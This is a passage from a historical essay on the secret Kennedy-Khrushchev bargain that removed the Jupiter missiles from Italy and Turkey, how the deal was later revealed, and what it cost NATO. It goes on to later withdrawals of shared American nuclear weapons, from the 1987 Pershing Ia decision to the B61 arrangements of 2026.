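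The department also worried that too much secrecy would create an "air of mystery", so it opposed stopping people from photographing missiles on the road. An Italian official and an American diplomat in Rome agreed to forbid photographs from helicopters but allow pictures of trucks carrying missiles away. McNaughton, who ran the removal for the Pentagon, reported these arrangements to Bundy and wrote that the missiles would go to a "grave yard".

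The administration wanted newspapers to cover the submarines. On 14 April, the day before dismantling began in Turkey, the Polaris submarine USS *Sam Houston* arrived at Izmir. Turkish dignitaries went to see it, and one headline read "Submarine which scares Soviets is in Izmir". The American embassy called the visit a success from every point of view.

### The gap in the war plan

The forty-five Jupiters had targets in the American nuclear war plan, including Soviet bomber bases and military control centres. *Summary of Discussions by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Deputy Director* (Spilman, 1963) records a meeting on 21 January at which the Chiefs asked Admiral Roy Johnson, the deputy director of the targeting staff, how to cover those targets. Johnson said that retargeting would take 90 days, but several months for the Polaris submarines because it meant "cutting new cards for the computers".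 One submarine would also be unavailable while it sailed from its base in Scotland to the Mediterranean. Johnson expected the shortage to matter less after July, as more intercontinental missiles came into service.

The ninety days from that meeting ran until 21 April, three weeks after the Italian missiles went out of service. Some loss of coverage that spring was therefore likely, even if the submarines arrived on time.

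Norstad, who was about to leave his command, opposed the withdrawal. Taylor (1963), in *Withdrawal of Italian and Turkish JUPITERs*, passed Norstad's views to McNamara on 10 January, remarking that events had made some of the commanders' comments out of date. On 5 January, Kennedy had approved the approach to the Italian and Turkish governments.

Norstad's main argument was that existing Western forces could expect to destroy only 25 per cent of the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, compared with 80 per cent of the intercontinental missiles that threatened the United States. American officials had been telling the allies that both threats had the same priority. Losing the Jupiters and the British Thors would make the coverage of Europe's threat worse, and Norstad thought NATO would see the submarines as "merely a redistribution of the remaining force". The Navy's Atlantic commander unintentionally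 gave him some support by assuring the Chiefs that sending some submarines to the Mediterranean would leave the same number of missiles at sea as keeping them all in the Norwegian Sea.

Norstad, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), also doubted "the authority or the propriety of the US taking unilateral action", given the NATO procedures that had made the missiles available to SACEUR. He did not name a rule that forbade it.

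The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Norstad's successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, arguments to use with the Italians, the Turks and the North Atlantic Council. In *Rationale of the JUPITER Decision* (1963), the Chiefs expected American strategic missiles to increase from 350 to about 800 during the year, with some of the new ones aimed at NATO's targets. Norstad's objection was therefore strongest in the first half of 1963.

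The allies heard a more reassuring account than Taylor did. The targeting staff had warned him that some targets would have no missile aimed at them until the retargeting was finished. In the draft of the State Department's *Memorandum For The North Atlantic Council*, the three governments promised that other missiles would cover the Jupiters' targets and that the "timely damage" NATO could expect to inflict would not fall. NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, seems to have guessed that some targets would go uncovered, since he said he saw no serious problem even if the change caused "some reduction in target coverage".

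### Polaris and Jupiter compared

The Joint Chiefs also sent Lemnitzer a comparison of the two missiles. Nash later turned their figures into percentages:

| | Jupiter | Polaris A-2 | Change, according to Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 55% | 70% | 27% better |
| Distance from the target within which half the warheads should land | 2 nautical miles | 1.5 nautical miles | 25% more accurate |
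| Explosive power | 1.45 megatons | 0.5 megatons | 65% less destructive |
| Chance of surviving an attack | 5% or 50%, depending on warning | 100% | 100% better without warning, 1,900% better with it |

Nash seems to have swapped the two survival figures. In his version, a Jupiter was less likely to survive an attack if its crew had warning, which makes little sense. The 5 per cent must be for a surprise attack, so the 1,900 per cent improvement applies to that case.

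By these figures, the Jupiters were a weak means of retaliation. A surprise attack on all forty-five would have left about two, of which probably only one would have worked. On a single Polaris submarine, eleven of the sixteen missiles would likely have worked. With warning, about twelve Jupiters would have survived and worked, roughly as many as on one submarine. But the whole Jupiter force carried about eight times the explosive power of one submarine.

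Air Force leaders still thought the withdrawal premature. General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff, complained that the concrete for some of the launching pads had just been poured. Nash calls this an exaggeration, but construction in Turkey had officially finished only in December 1962. The squadron there was also running well. According to an Air Force report that Criss cites, 91 per cent of the Turkish missiles were in commission in the second half of 1962, compared with NATO's standard of 70 per cent.

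### Who controlled the submarines

The Joint Staff had been considering who would control the submarines since December. Wilson, in *Planning Requirements Resulting From the Nassau Pact and the JUPITER Decision*, expected them to come under the same operational control as the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean. SACEUR would choose their targets, as he had for the Jupiters. In discussing the nuclear force that NATO hoped to create, Wilson also noted that American forces had to stay under American control unless Congress changed the law, and that each government kept a veto over NATO's use of its own forces. Applied to the Mediterranean patrols, that rule gave a veto to the United States but not to Italy or Turkey, which owned none of the submarines.

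The American Embassy in Rome reported the final notes with Italy to Washington in *Exchange of Notes Affecting Replacement of Jupiter Missiles in Italy* (1963). Like the draft, the notes assigned the submarines to SACEUR.

| | Jupiter | Polaris in the Mediterranean |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Host state (missile), United States (warhead) | United States |
| Warhead custody | American forces | American forces |
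| Location | Fixed sites in Italy and Turkey | At sea |
| Crew | Italians in Italy; mostly Americans in Turkey | US Navy |
| Consent to launch | United States and host state | United States only |
| Targeting | SACEUR | SACEUR, with Italian and Turkish officers taking part |

Criss found that the Turkish air force took over its first Jupiter launch position on 19 October 1962, three days before Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. Turkey therefore lost the missiles before its own airmen had operated most of them.

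After joint crews were refused, Italy and Turkey's only role in Polaris was to help choose targets. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Message 8569 to USCINCEUR* (1963), American planners had prepared guidance on this role by 8 February. No published document gives Italian or Turkish officers the right to reject a target or forbid a launch.

Wilson's paper suggests why the Americans found targeting easy to share. He worried about how to make the planned NATO force worth contributing to for countries without nuclear weapons, which could not have "their fingers on the trigger". One of his answers was that the "privilege of participating in targeting" might persuade them. Taking part in targeting could let Italian and Turkish officers learn something about the war plan and argue about it, which had some value if Norstad was right that Europe's targets came second, but it did not replace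 the power to refuse.

The visits had similar limits. Taylor proposed taking Turkish observers on a daylight cruise but barring them from the communications and nuclear propulsion compartments.

The Americans also decided how many submarines to send. Wilson recorded a commitment to Turkey to keep one submarine in the eastern Mediterranean in place of its Jupiters. Matching Italy's thirty Jupiters would take two more submarines. Washington assigned three. The first was on station by 30 March and the second by 12 April, and the third was due in June. But the patrol plan required at least one submarine in the Mediterranean at any time, so it guaranteed only sixteen missiles in place of the forty-five Jupiters.

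### More safety and less say

Nobody ever fired a Jupiter in war, so the United States never overrode either host's veto on use. The veto ended because the Americans removed the missiles it applied to and gave their targets to weapons that needed no consent from Rome or Ankara. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended this substitution for Turkey in 1961. Italy kept a say over other American nuclear weapons on its soil under a separate consent agreement of January 1962.

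Both countries became safer in some respects. As the draft memorandum to the council acknowledged, the Jupiters were a high-priority target for a Soviet first strike. Removing them gave the Soviet Union fewer reasons to attack the areas around the bases early in a war, and ended the old worry that a host might fire them without permission. Nash adds that the withdrawal freed more than two thousand skilled technicians in each country for other work.

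The Jupiters may also have posed a risk of accidents. *Operational Jupiter 1962-1963*, a collection of photographs from the Turkish sites, reports that lightning struck armed Jupiters in Italy four times between October 1961 and August 1962, and partly armed the warheads on two of those occasions. The collection quotes Wikipedia for this, which is a weak source for such a serious claim.

How much protection the hosts gave up is less clear. A surprise attack would have destroyed almost all the Jupiters, leaving the hosts with little to veto. Their veto mattered most if NATO was considering firing first, because Italy or Turkey could have refused to let the missiles be launched from its territory. Even then, it could not have kept them out of a nuclear war, because the United States could use its bombers, submarines and intercontinental missiles without asking them. On military grounds the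 exchange was probably good for both countries. But the Italian and Turkish governments had valued the Jupiters largely because the missiles gave them a part in nuclear decisions, and the Polaris submarines gave them a much smaller one.

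## How the bargain came to light and what it cost the alliance, 1963 to today

Many people suspected a trade from the start. Kissinger heard about one from almost everyone he met in Rome in January 1963, and several American senators doubted the official story. One of them, John Stennis of Mississippi, was convinced there had been a trade, according to Portside. But nobody outside the Soviet leadership and the nine Americans who knew had proof, and the Kennedy administration worked to keep the trade secret.

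### The denials

After Khrushchev accepted the terms, Kennedy telephoned the former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and denied any quid pro quo. Recordings of the calls are among the documents described in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), a reprint of research by the National Security Archive. On 29 October the State Department told Hare and Finletter that they could assure other embassies that "no 'deal' of any kind was made involving Turkey". Seydi reports that the Turkish government thanked Kennedy the same day for refusing to bargain over its bases.

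Administration officials also denied the deal to Congress. In 1963 testimony quoted by Bernstein, McNamara told the House Appropriations Committee that "without any qualifications whatsoever there was absolutely no deal" with the Soviet Union to remove the Jupiters from Turkey or Italy. Rusk gave Congress similar assurances. Bundy later defended such statements as usually true "in the narrowest sense", because Robert Kennedy had offered an assurance and refused to call it a bargain. That defence is hard to apply to McNamara, who had explicitly ruled out any qualifications.

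The administration also let Adlai Stevenson take the blame for proposing a trade. In early December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article on the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett. They quoted an "unadmiring official" who said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler. The official also said Stevenson had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. By then Kennedy had secretly promised to give up the missiles in Turkey, as Stevenson had advised.

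Letters between Alsop and his editor, Clay Blair, indicate that the unadmiring official was Kennedy. In March 1964, after Kennedy's death, Blair urged Alsop to write about the president's part in the article and asked whether he still had the manuscript with Kennedy's pencilled changes. Alsop refused. He said he had sent the manuscript to Kennedy as a Christmas present and that it had long since been "reduced to ashes". Alsop's son told the historian Gregg Herken that Kennedy had written in the line about Munich. This is good evidence, but it can't be checked against the manuscript, which no longer exists.

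The secrecy also led people to give false testimony that they believed. McNamara had hidden the reason for the removal from McNaughton, who told an interviewer for the Kennedy Library that it had nothing to do with settling the crisis. A historian who trusted McNaughton as the best-placed witness would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### From hints to proof

The first public hint came from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, which appeared in 1969, a year after his assassination. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be no quid pro quo, but also that the missiles in Turkey and Italy would be gone "within a short time after this crisis was over". The book publicly revealed for the first time that the two men had discussed the Jupiters, but it could not establish that there was a bargain because Kennedy's account explicitly denied one.

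In January 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister during the crisis, told the Turkish parliament that the Americans had said they were removing the missiles because they were outmoded. "However we later learned that they had made a deal with the USSR," he said. It was the first such statement from someone who had led a host government, but he did not explain how Turkey had learned of the deal. The National Security Archive dates the discovery to 1963 and calls its source obscure. İnönü spoke after *Thirteen Days* had come out, so he may have attributed to 1963 what he learned later.

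In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison inferred a bargain from Robert Kennedy's words and wrote that "it could not have been plainer". He was right, but his inference rested largely on a text that Sorensen had edited to hide the bargain. Others read the same passage differently, and Bernstein lists Ronald Steel and James Nathan among the critics who denied there was any agreement.

Soviet accounts did not settle the argument. Anatoly Gromyko, the son of the Soviet foreign minister, wrote in 1971 of "a specific promise" but cited *Thirteen Days* as his source. The first volume of Khrushchev's memoirs, published in the West in 1970, described Robert Kennedy's talk with Dobrynin without mentioning the Jupiters. In the second, published in 1974, Khrushchev said flatly that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from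 Cuba. Khrushchev had dictated his recollections after losing power and had an obvious reason to show that he had got something in return. He also seems to have been wrong to include Italy in the promise.

American documents began to emerge in the 1970s. Arthur Schlesinger, a former aide to President Kennedy, had the family's permission to use Robert Kennedy's papers and quoted part of the memorandum of 30 October 1962 in a 1978 biography. Bernstein, who could not see those papers, worked from newly declassified minutes and cables. He concluded in 1980 that President Kennedy had privately offered a "hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey later.

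Bernstein's article based the argument on documents, but his evidence for the promise itself still came from the American side, which made the promise look weaker than it was. In Robert Kennedy's version, NATO had to decide, so Bernstein asked why the Soviets should have relied on its future approval. Dobrynin's cable later answered much of that question, because it described NATO's procedures only as a cause of delay.

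Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988) confirmed the assurance, named those who knew of it and described the agreement to keep it secret. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," he wrote, though he still called it a unilateral assurance.

Sorensen went further at a conference in Moscow in January 1989. Dobrynin complained there that *Thirteen Days* did not make clear that the Turkish missiles were part of the settlement. Sorensen then made what he called a confession about his editing of the diary, which he had done when the deal was still secret even in the United States. The National Security Archive treats this as the first authoritative American admission. Sorensen had been in the Oval Office when the president approved the message, but he had not attended Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin and could not say exactly what the two men had agreed. Rusk's memoir, published the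 following year, still described the message as information and not a public pledge.

Dobrynin's cable of 27 October 1962 supplied the missing contemporary account. The Japanese broadcaster NHK obtained a copy from the Russian Foreign Ministry, and Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein published it in English in 1994. The cable is one side's report of a private talk, and the released copy has about a line and a half blanked out. The Cold War International History Project's *Bulletin* (1995) noted that the Russian documents on the crisis came without telegram numbers or archive file locations, which made them harder to check. But by then Sorensen had confirmed the main point, contradicting his own earlier work, and the missiles had left on roughly the schedule the cable recorded.

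Later releases mostly added detail. Around the fiftieth anniversary in 2012, the Kennedy Library and the National Archives opened seven boxes of Robert Kennedy's papers on the crisis, according to speakers at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The two collections that Burr and Nuti published in 2023 document how Washington carried out the promise. They contain little about the promise itself, because most of the officials who wrote the documents did not know about it. President Kennedy's role in the months after the promise is also hard to trace.

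### What is still secret

The most important missing documents are the Turkish ones: the detailed terms of the deployment, the notes of April 1963 and the record of General Wood's talks. Until they are released, nobody outside the two governments can check whether Turkey ever had a legal right to stop a withdrawal.

Historians also lack McNaughton's records as the Pentagon's general counsel. When reviewing papers for release, the Pentagon has sometimes deleted the names of Italy and Turkey on the grounds that mentioning them would seriously harm relations with a foreign government. Yet the Italian Air Force has republished a history of its missile brigade, with photographs, interviews and diagrams of the operating instructions. Burr and Nuti reasonably call some of the Pentagon's arguments "specious".

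Historians will probably never fill some gaps, such as the one left by Rusk's lost telephone records. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis Project Postings* lists no new collection on the Jupiters since April 2023, though its entries run to April 2026.

### What it cost NATO

American officials had feared serious damage. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff, who did not know about the promise, warned in November 1962 that removing the missiles early could create "one hell of a mess". He expected people to see it as a retreat of American power, and he expected the Soviet Union to encourage that view. Hare thought a poor substitute for the Jupiters could open "several Pandora boxes".

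Nash judges that the lasting effect on NATO was negligible, and the two hosts' behaviour largely supports him. Both stayed in the alliance. Turkey kept American bases, and in 1964 it sent sailors to the *Ricketts*, an American warship on which several NATO countries were testing mixed crews for the proposed nuclear fleet. Turkey soon withdrew them because of the cost and because it saw little benefit. Criss notes that removing the missiles helped Italy's Christian Democrats and Socialists reach a consensus.

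French reactions are harder to connect to the missiles. Kennedy had worried that President Charles de Gaulle would accuse him of selling out an ally. On 14 January 1963 de Gaulle criticised NATO at a press conference, which alarmed American officials. Gilpatric told Fanfani in February that if Americans felt "unwanted" in Europe, there might be pressure to limit their military presence there. But de Gaulle spoke before Italy or Turkey had announced that the missiles would go, although newspapers were already discussing their removal. The withdrawal suited his argument, but he had already doubted for years that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, and France had tested its own bomb in 1960.

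Nash also sees a benefit in the exchange, which he calls the first agreement of the arms race under which both sides dismantled some of their working nuclear delivery systems, almost ten years before the SALT I treaty of 1972. This is a fair description of what happened to the missiles. But because both governments concealed the bargain, it could hardly serve as a public model for later negotiators, and the secrecy left the impression that Kennedy had won by refusing to give anything up.

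The main weakness in the case that the bargain did the alliance negligible harm is that the allies never had to react to proof of it while the missiles still mattered. They reacted to a withdrawal that two host governments had publicly accepted, and to rumours that Washington denied. Their mild reaction is weak evidence of how they would have responded if Dobrynin's cable had appeared in 1963. But several allies had been ready to accept an open trade in October 1962, so the reaction outside Turkey and West Germany might have been fairly mild even then.

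### The debate in Turkey

Early Turkish criticism was mostly about money and the country's importance to the West. On 23 January 1963 Çetin Altan, a columnist for the newspaper *Milliyet*, wrote that the word "replaced" was a transparent attempt to soothe Turkish feelings, since the new missiles would be on a submarine offshore. He argued that the Americans were simply taking the bases away, and that Turkey would no longer be able to ask for aid by saying "we are a NATO base". The next day another newspaper, *Yeni Gün*, asked why the old missiles had stayed so long when Polaris already existed. It suspected that Turkish governments had kept them to protect Western aid, and called that a dangerous thing to depend on.

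Turkish Foreign Minister Erkin did not know about the promise, but he had his own reason to reject talk of a trade, because he understood that any connection with Cuba would make his government look weak. He told the Senate on 17 January that Moscow had tried to bargain over the missiles and that the White House had refused. A few days later he asked the Americans to say that the three governments had been discussing modernisation for some time, rather than announce that the Americans had proposed the withdrawal and Turkey had accepted it.

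Historians disagree about when the Turks found out. Seydi writes that the authorities learned of the deal within a few months of the crisis, and that they and the public were bitterly disappointed. His main evidence is İnönü's speech seven years later. Criss places the leak around the middle of 1964 and thinks it probably came from the Soviet embassy in Ankara. If so, Moscow waited until revealing the deal could no longer endanger the withdrawal. Neither account identifies a document that reached the Turkish government.

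### The Johnson letter

In June 1964 Turkey was preparing to land troops in Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots were fighting. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, wrote to İnönü to stop him. In Criss's paraphrase, Johnson warned that NATO would not be obliged to defend Turkey if its action on the island led to a Soviet attack.

Johnson's letter was a more direct blow than the missile bargain. The Jupiters had been one sign of the American commitment to Turkey, and Washington had offered another in their place. Johnson was now questioning the commitment itself, and he did so in writing, so nobody had to infer it from a deadline or a rumour. The dispute was over Cyprus, which mattered far more to most Turks than the missiles did.

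The two grievances strengthened each other. Turkey's 1961 constitution had widened freedom of the press and of association, so people could debate foreign policy much more openly. According to Criss, the Turkish left wholeheartedly believed the story of the missile trade long before scholars could confirm it. Left-wing critics argued that if Turkey suffered a nuclear attack, its allies would use it as a bargaining chip instead of retaliating. Johnson's letter made their argument seem more plausible, and the missile story made the letter look like part of a pattern.

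Criss concludes that the crisis and the letter clearly contributed to the growing split between left and right in Turkey, though they were not the only causes. She also describes a longer change in how Turkey dealt with the United States. In July 1969 the two countries signed a defence cooperation agreement that consolidated many earlier accords, some of them unwritten. By 1970 Turkey had announced the end of a 1954 agreement on military facilities, and from then on it made use of the bases depend on its own political decision.

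It is hard to attribute much of that change to the Jupiters. Criss herself mentions other disputes, over Cyprus, the legal status of American forces, opium growing and American flights from Turkish territory, including those of the U-2 that had used the base at İncirlik before the Soviet Union shot it down in 1960. These arguments about what Americans could do in Turkey continued after the missiles left in 1963.

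Seydi puts more weight on Cyprus. He attributes Turkey's shift away from a foreign policy built almost entirely around the West to disputes that came after the missile crisis, and rejects the common view that the crisis caused it. His account of earlier years supports this, since the Menderes government had sought Soviet money from 1958 and planned an exchange of visits with Khrushchev before the 1960 coup. Removing the missiles also made it easier to improve relations with Moscow, because it ended a major Soviet complaint.

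Nash and Criss can both be largely right, since Nash judges the effect on NATO and Criss is mainly concerned with Turkish politics and Turkey's relations with Washington. The bargain did little visible harm to the alliance as an institution, but it gave Turkish critics a true story about American unreliability, which became much more damaging after Johnson's letter. The letter would probably have caused most of the same anger even without the missile bargain, while the story of the bargain might have remained a minor grievance without the Cyprus crisis.

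### Whether secrecy lowered the cost

Secrecy worked well for the Kennedy administration at first. It avoided an open quarrel in NATO during the crisis, let Italy and Turkey present the withdrawal as modernisation, and protected Kennedy from the charge that he had given in to a threat. By the time Sorensen confessed, the Cold War was nearly over, and few people in the allied governments had any reason to act on the news.

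In Turkey, secrecy delayed some of the damage to the alliance and probably added to it. Criss argues that Kennedy's failure to confide in İnönü mattered more for the alliance than the trade did. She thinks that İnönü, an experienced diplomat, might have offered to give up the missiles himself if the Americans had approached him between 22 and 26 October. This is possible but optimistic, since Hare expected strong resistance at the time and the Turkish generals were still causing difficulties five months later, when nobody was threatening war. Even so, if consulted, İnönü would at least have known what his ally was considering. In a 1970 speech to parliament, he concluded that Turkey should not let the Americans drag it into an unwanted crisis.

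The allies waited a little over six years for the first public hint and more than twenty-six for an authoritative American admission. Dobrynin's cable appeared in English about thirty-two years after he wrote it. İnönü died in 1973, knowing or strongly suspecting that there had been a deal but without public proof.

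## Later withdrawals of shared nuclear weapons, 1987 to 2026

The United States continued to share nuclear weapons with its allies after the Jupiters left. According to the National Security Archive, it had stored aircraft bombs and warheads for short-range Honest John missiles in Turkey since 1959, and it added nuclear howitzer shells there in 1965. In West Germany, it held the warheads for missiles that the German air force owned. Most of these weapons have since been removed. How they were removed helps show what was specific to the Cuban crisis and what followed from American ownership of the warheads.

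### West Germany's Pershing Ia missiles, 1987

West Germany had 72 Pershing Ia missiles, which could reach the Vistula in Poland. Geiger's chapter *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, based largely on German diplomatic files, puts their range at about 750 kilometres and the end of their service life in the early 1990s. Like the Jupiters, they mattered to their owner mainly because they gave it a share in NATO's nuclear forces. The rest of West Germany's share was its Tornado aircraft, which could carry American nuclear bombs.

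In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would abolish their own ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 28 April the Soviet delegation in Geneva demanded that the treaty also cover the German missiles. American officials replied that weapons in an established programme of cooperation with an ally were outside the talks, and they repeated this all summer. On 8 June President Ronald Reagan told Chancellor Helmut Kohl that the question was "off the table".

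Divided ownership of the weapons made it easier for both allies to refuse to negotiate over them. In July the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to a German delegation that he was getting nowhere with either government. The Americans said they could not negotiate about German missiles, and the Germans said the warheads were American and Bonn was not a party to the talks.

Kohl's coalition disagreed about whether to keep the missiles. Many of his Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, wanted to keep them. The Free Democrats, led by Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher, did not think old missiles were worth losing a treaty over, and in June Genscher privately told an East German emissary that he would not mind losing them. In late July a Defence Ministry spokesman still promised to keep all 72 as long as the Soviet Union had superior conventional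 forces (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987).

On 18 August the Soviet ambassador visited Genscher, who was on holiday in the south of France, to warn him that the treaty was at risk and suggest that Bonn solve the problem on its own initiative. Genscher won over several leading Christian Democrats and then Kohl. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would not modernise its Pershings and would dismantle them, provided that the superpowers ratified the treaty and eliminated their own missiles on schedule.

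#### How free Kohl was

A White House official insisted that Kohl had been under "absolutely no pressure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offer Puts Arms Pact in Reach* (1987), but the German files that Geiger used suggest otherwise. In July the ambassador in Washington warned that Secretary of State George Shultz might sacrifice the missiles despite every promise. German diplomats left talks with the American delegation in Geneva convinced that it wanted Bonn to solve the problem for the United States. Others feared that Washington would blame Germany if the treaty failed. These were German interpretations of what the Americans wanted, and in August Shultz was still assuring Genscher that he would keep the Pershings out of the agreement. But German officials plainly did not think they could rely on those assurances indefinitely.

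Kohl also had his own reasons. Most West Germans wanted the treaty, and the East German leader, Erich Honecker, was about to make a historic visit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Prospects brighten for superpower arms accord* reported that the missiles would be obsolete in 1991 or 1992, and that Bonn had already quietly told Washington it would not modernise them. West Germany sent them to the United States for destruction between April 1990 and the autumn of 1991, so the pledge probably shortened their service by a year or two at most.

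Accounts differ on how much warning Washington had. Geiger writes that the announcement took it completely by surprise. Time reported that Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik had telephoned Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, the day before, and the Los Angeles Times reported two days of discussions with the White House. The American statement on the day of the announcement (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1987) set out Kohl's conditions in four points, which would have been difficult without notice. It also called the missiles' future a matter for West Germany to decide "in consultation with NATO", although Kohl had not consulted the other allies. He had also not consulted the CSU, which accused him of breaking his word and withdrew its ministers from the cabinet for some weeks.

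#### What happened to the warheads

Kohl could give up the missiles, but the Soviet government was at least as interested in the American warheads. On 2 September a State Department spokeswoman said the United States would withdraw the warheads once the missiles were gone, but would not negotiate with Moscow about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Remove Warheads on Pershings* (1987). A secret White House paper of 10 September, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The President* (2025), called the warheads the only major issue left between the superpowers. Its drafters wanted to preserve the principle that cooperation with allies was not negotiable, and hoped the German and American public statements would satisfy the Soviets.

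The Soviets got a firmer commitment. Later that month Shultz and Shevardnadze accepted Bonn's offer as the solution for the missiles, and the United States agreed to treat the warheads like those on its own missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *Final Agreement on Arms Pact Expected Today* reported in October. This led to a paragraph in the treaty's rules for destroying weapons, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*. The paragraph, which does not mention Germany, requires each party to bring home and destroy, in the last fifteen days of the elimination period, any re-entry vehicles that "by unilateral decision" have been released from existing programmes of cooperation.

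The United States had therefore made a commitment to Moscow about an ally's weapons after saying all summer that it would not. As in 1962, officials described a negotiated step as a unilateral one. The ally's position was considerably different, though, because the Soviet demand was public, Kohl knew what both superpowers wanted, and he set the conditions himself. The protocol, unlike Kennedy's promise, was also part of a published treaty.

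### The withdrawals of 1991

In the next dispute, a host state refused new weapons. The United States and Britain wanted NATO to modernise its short-range nuclear missiles, most of which would have stood in West Germany. Kohl and Genscher resisted, partly by citing what they had given up in 1987. According to Geiger, a NATO summit in May 1989 postponed the decision until 1992, and President George H. W. Bush abandoned the plan in May 1990, after the Berlin Wall fell. That July, NATO's leaders called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe once there was an agreement with the Soviet Union.

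On 27 September 1991, without waiting for an agreement, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use on or near a battlefield. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) explains that Bush's main worry was the Soviet arsenal. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who controlled it, and several Soviet republics with nuclear weapons on their territory were likely to become independent. Bush hoped that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would make similar cuts, but was ready to carry out most of his own regardless.

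The allies heard about the plan the same day, 27 September, when letters from Bush reached selected heads of government and NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, as their offices opened. Bush then telephoned Kohl, President François Mitterrand of France and Prime Minister John Major of Britain, as well as Gorbachev and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. He asked each for a reaction, but there was no time for detailed consultation. Kohl and Mitterrand welcomed the plan without reservation, and Major raised two points but apparently did not oppose it. Koch's list of calls includes no Italian or Turkish leader, although both countries' leaders may have received letters.

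The United States withdrew about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 Lance missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them all. Koch does not say how many were for allied guns and launchers and how many for American ones. The hosts' consent seems to have played no part in the timing, but the withdrawal was hardly an imposition. The allies had asked for the artillery to go, and the Germans had spent two years opposing new missiles. Bush withdrew more weapons, and did so sooner, than they had requested.

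Bush's announcement left the aircraft bombs in place, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported the next day that hundreds would stay in European depots. In mid-October NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy, announced a large reduction, which press reports put at half, from about 1,400 bombs to 700. Gorbachev had meanwhile proposed that both sides put their aircraft weapons into central storage, which would have removed all the American bombs from Europe. The United States and most of the allies, perhaps all of them, found this unacceptable, so the bombs that remained were ones that both Washington and its allies wanted to keep.

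### The bombs that remain

Bardio (2025), in *Towards a French nuclear umbrella*, puts the American stockpile in Europe at roughly 100 B61 bombs, down from 480 in 2005. The hosts are Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The governments publish no figures, and Bardio gives no separate number for Italy. In 2019 the National Security Archive referred to 50 bombs at İncirlik air base in Turkey.

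People still call the arrangement a dual key, which Bardio considers misleading. Only the American president can authorise the use of the bombs, and a host can veto only their use by its own aircraft. Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany are replacing those aircraft with the American F-35, so they will depend on the United States for the aircraft as well as the bombs.

The president could presumably order the bombs home at any time, though the agreements with the hosts are classified and may require consultation or even consent. A host also controls the ground around the base. This mattered in 1975, after Congress had stopped military aid to Turkey over its invasion of Cyprus and Turkey had begun to close American facilities. At a White House meeting, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said that to avoid a "nasty incident" the United States would tell the Turkish government there had been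 some "mistake" and then get the weapons out. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into what were presumably the storage areas. Schlesinger assumed that Washington could decide on its own to remove the weapons but would need a pretext to do it smoothly.

Calls to remove the bombs used to come from Europeans who disliked them. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, writes that this opposition largely faded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that Poland has repeatedly asked to join the sharing arrangements. Europeans now worry more that the Americans will leave. In its 2026 defence strategy, the Trump administration ranks Europe third among its regional priorities and expects the allies to provide their own conventional defence, though it keeps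 the nuclear guarantee. In the first months of 2026 the administration also threatened to annex Greenland, went to war with Iran without telling its allies, and threatened to withdraw from NATO.

In van Hooft's view, the most concrete European response is a rapid build-up of long-range conventional missiles. European states can use these to threaten important Russian targets without US permission, though van Hooft warns that they also make it easier to misread an attack. Some Europeans have hinted at building their own nuclear weapons, while others look to France. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", with a larger French arsenal and nuclear exercises involving several allies.

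### Could France provide a second key?

Bardio concludes that France could technically take over the American role in nuclear sharing but would face large political obstacles. France has about 290 warheads, nearly all deployed or available at short notice. Unless it built more, any warhead stationed in Germany or Belgium would leave one fewer for its existing missions. Bardio thinks France could afford to expand its arsenal, because it had about 550 warheads in the late 1980s. Macron's announcement, five months after the article appeared, makes that part of the argument more plausible.

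Sharing the French submarines would be even harder. Bardio sees no practical way to put a double-authorisation system on a nuclear submarine, which was roughly what the Italians and Turks had wanted in 1963. That leaves the French air force's nuclear missile, the ASMP-A, which has a range of about 500 kilometres and is carried by the Rafale fighter. The hosts would have to buy Rafales or adapt their own aircraft to the missile, or France would have to design a new bomb. Héloïse Fayet, an analyst Bardio quotes, thinks France is highly unlikely to transfer the missile, because it would lose sovereignty over the only missile in its airborne force.

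French doctrine is another difficulty. The B61 can produce small explosions for limited strikes, whereas France rejects tactical use and reserves its weapons for strategic retaliation. An ally holding a French key would therefore have a say over a weapon meant for the last stage of a war. It would have no more of a veto on removal than it has now, since France would own the warheads and could take them home. But the allies would gain a supplier that is in Europe and more obviously has a stake there. Macron's plan, as van Hooft describes it, includes coordination and exercises but no allied key.

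### What the cases have in common

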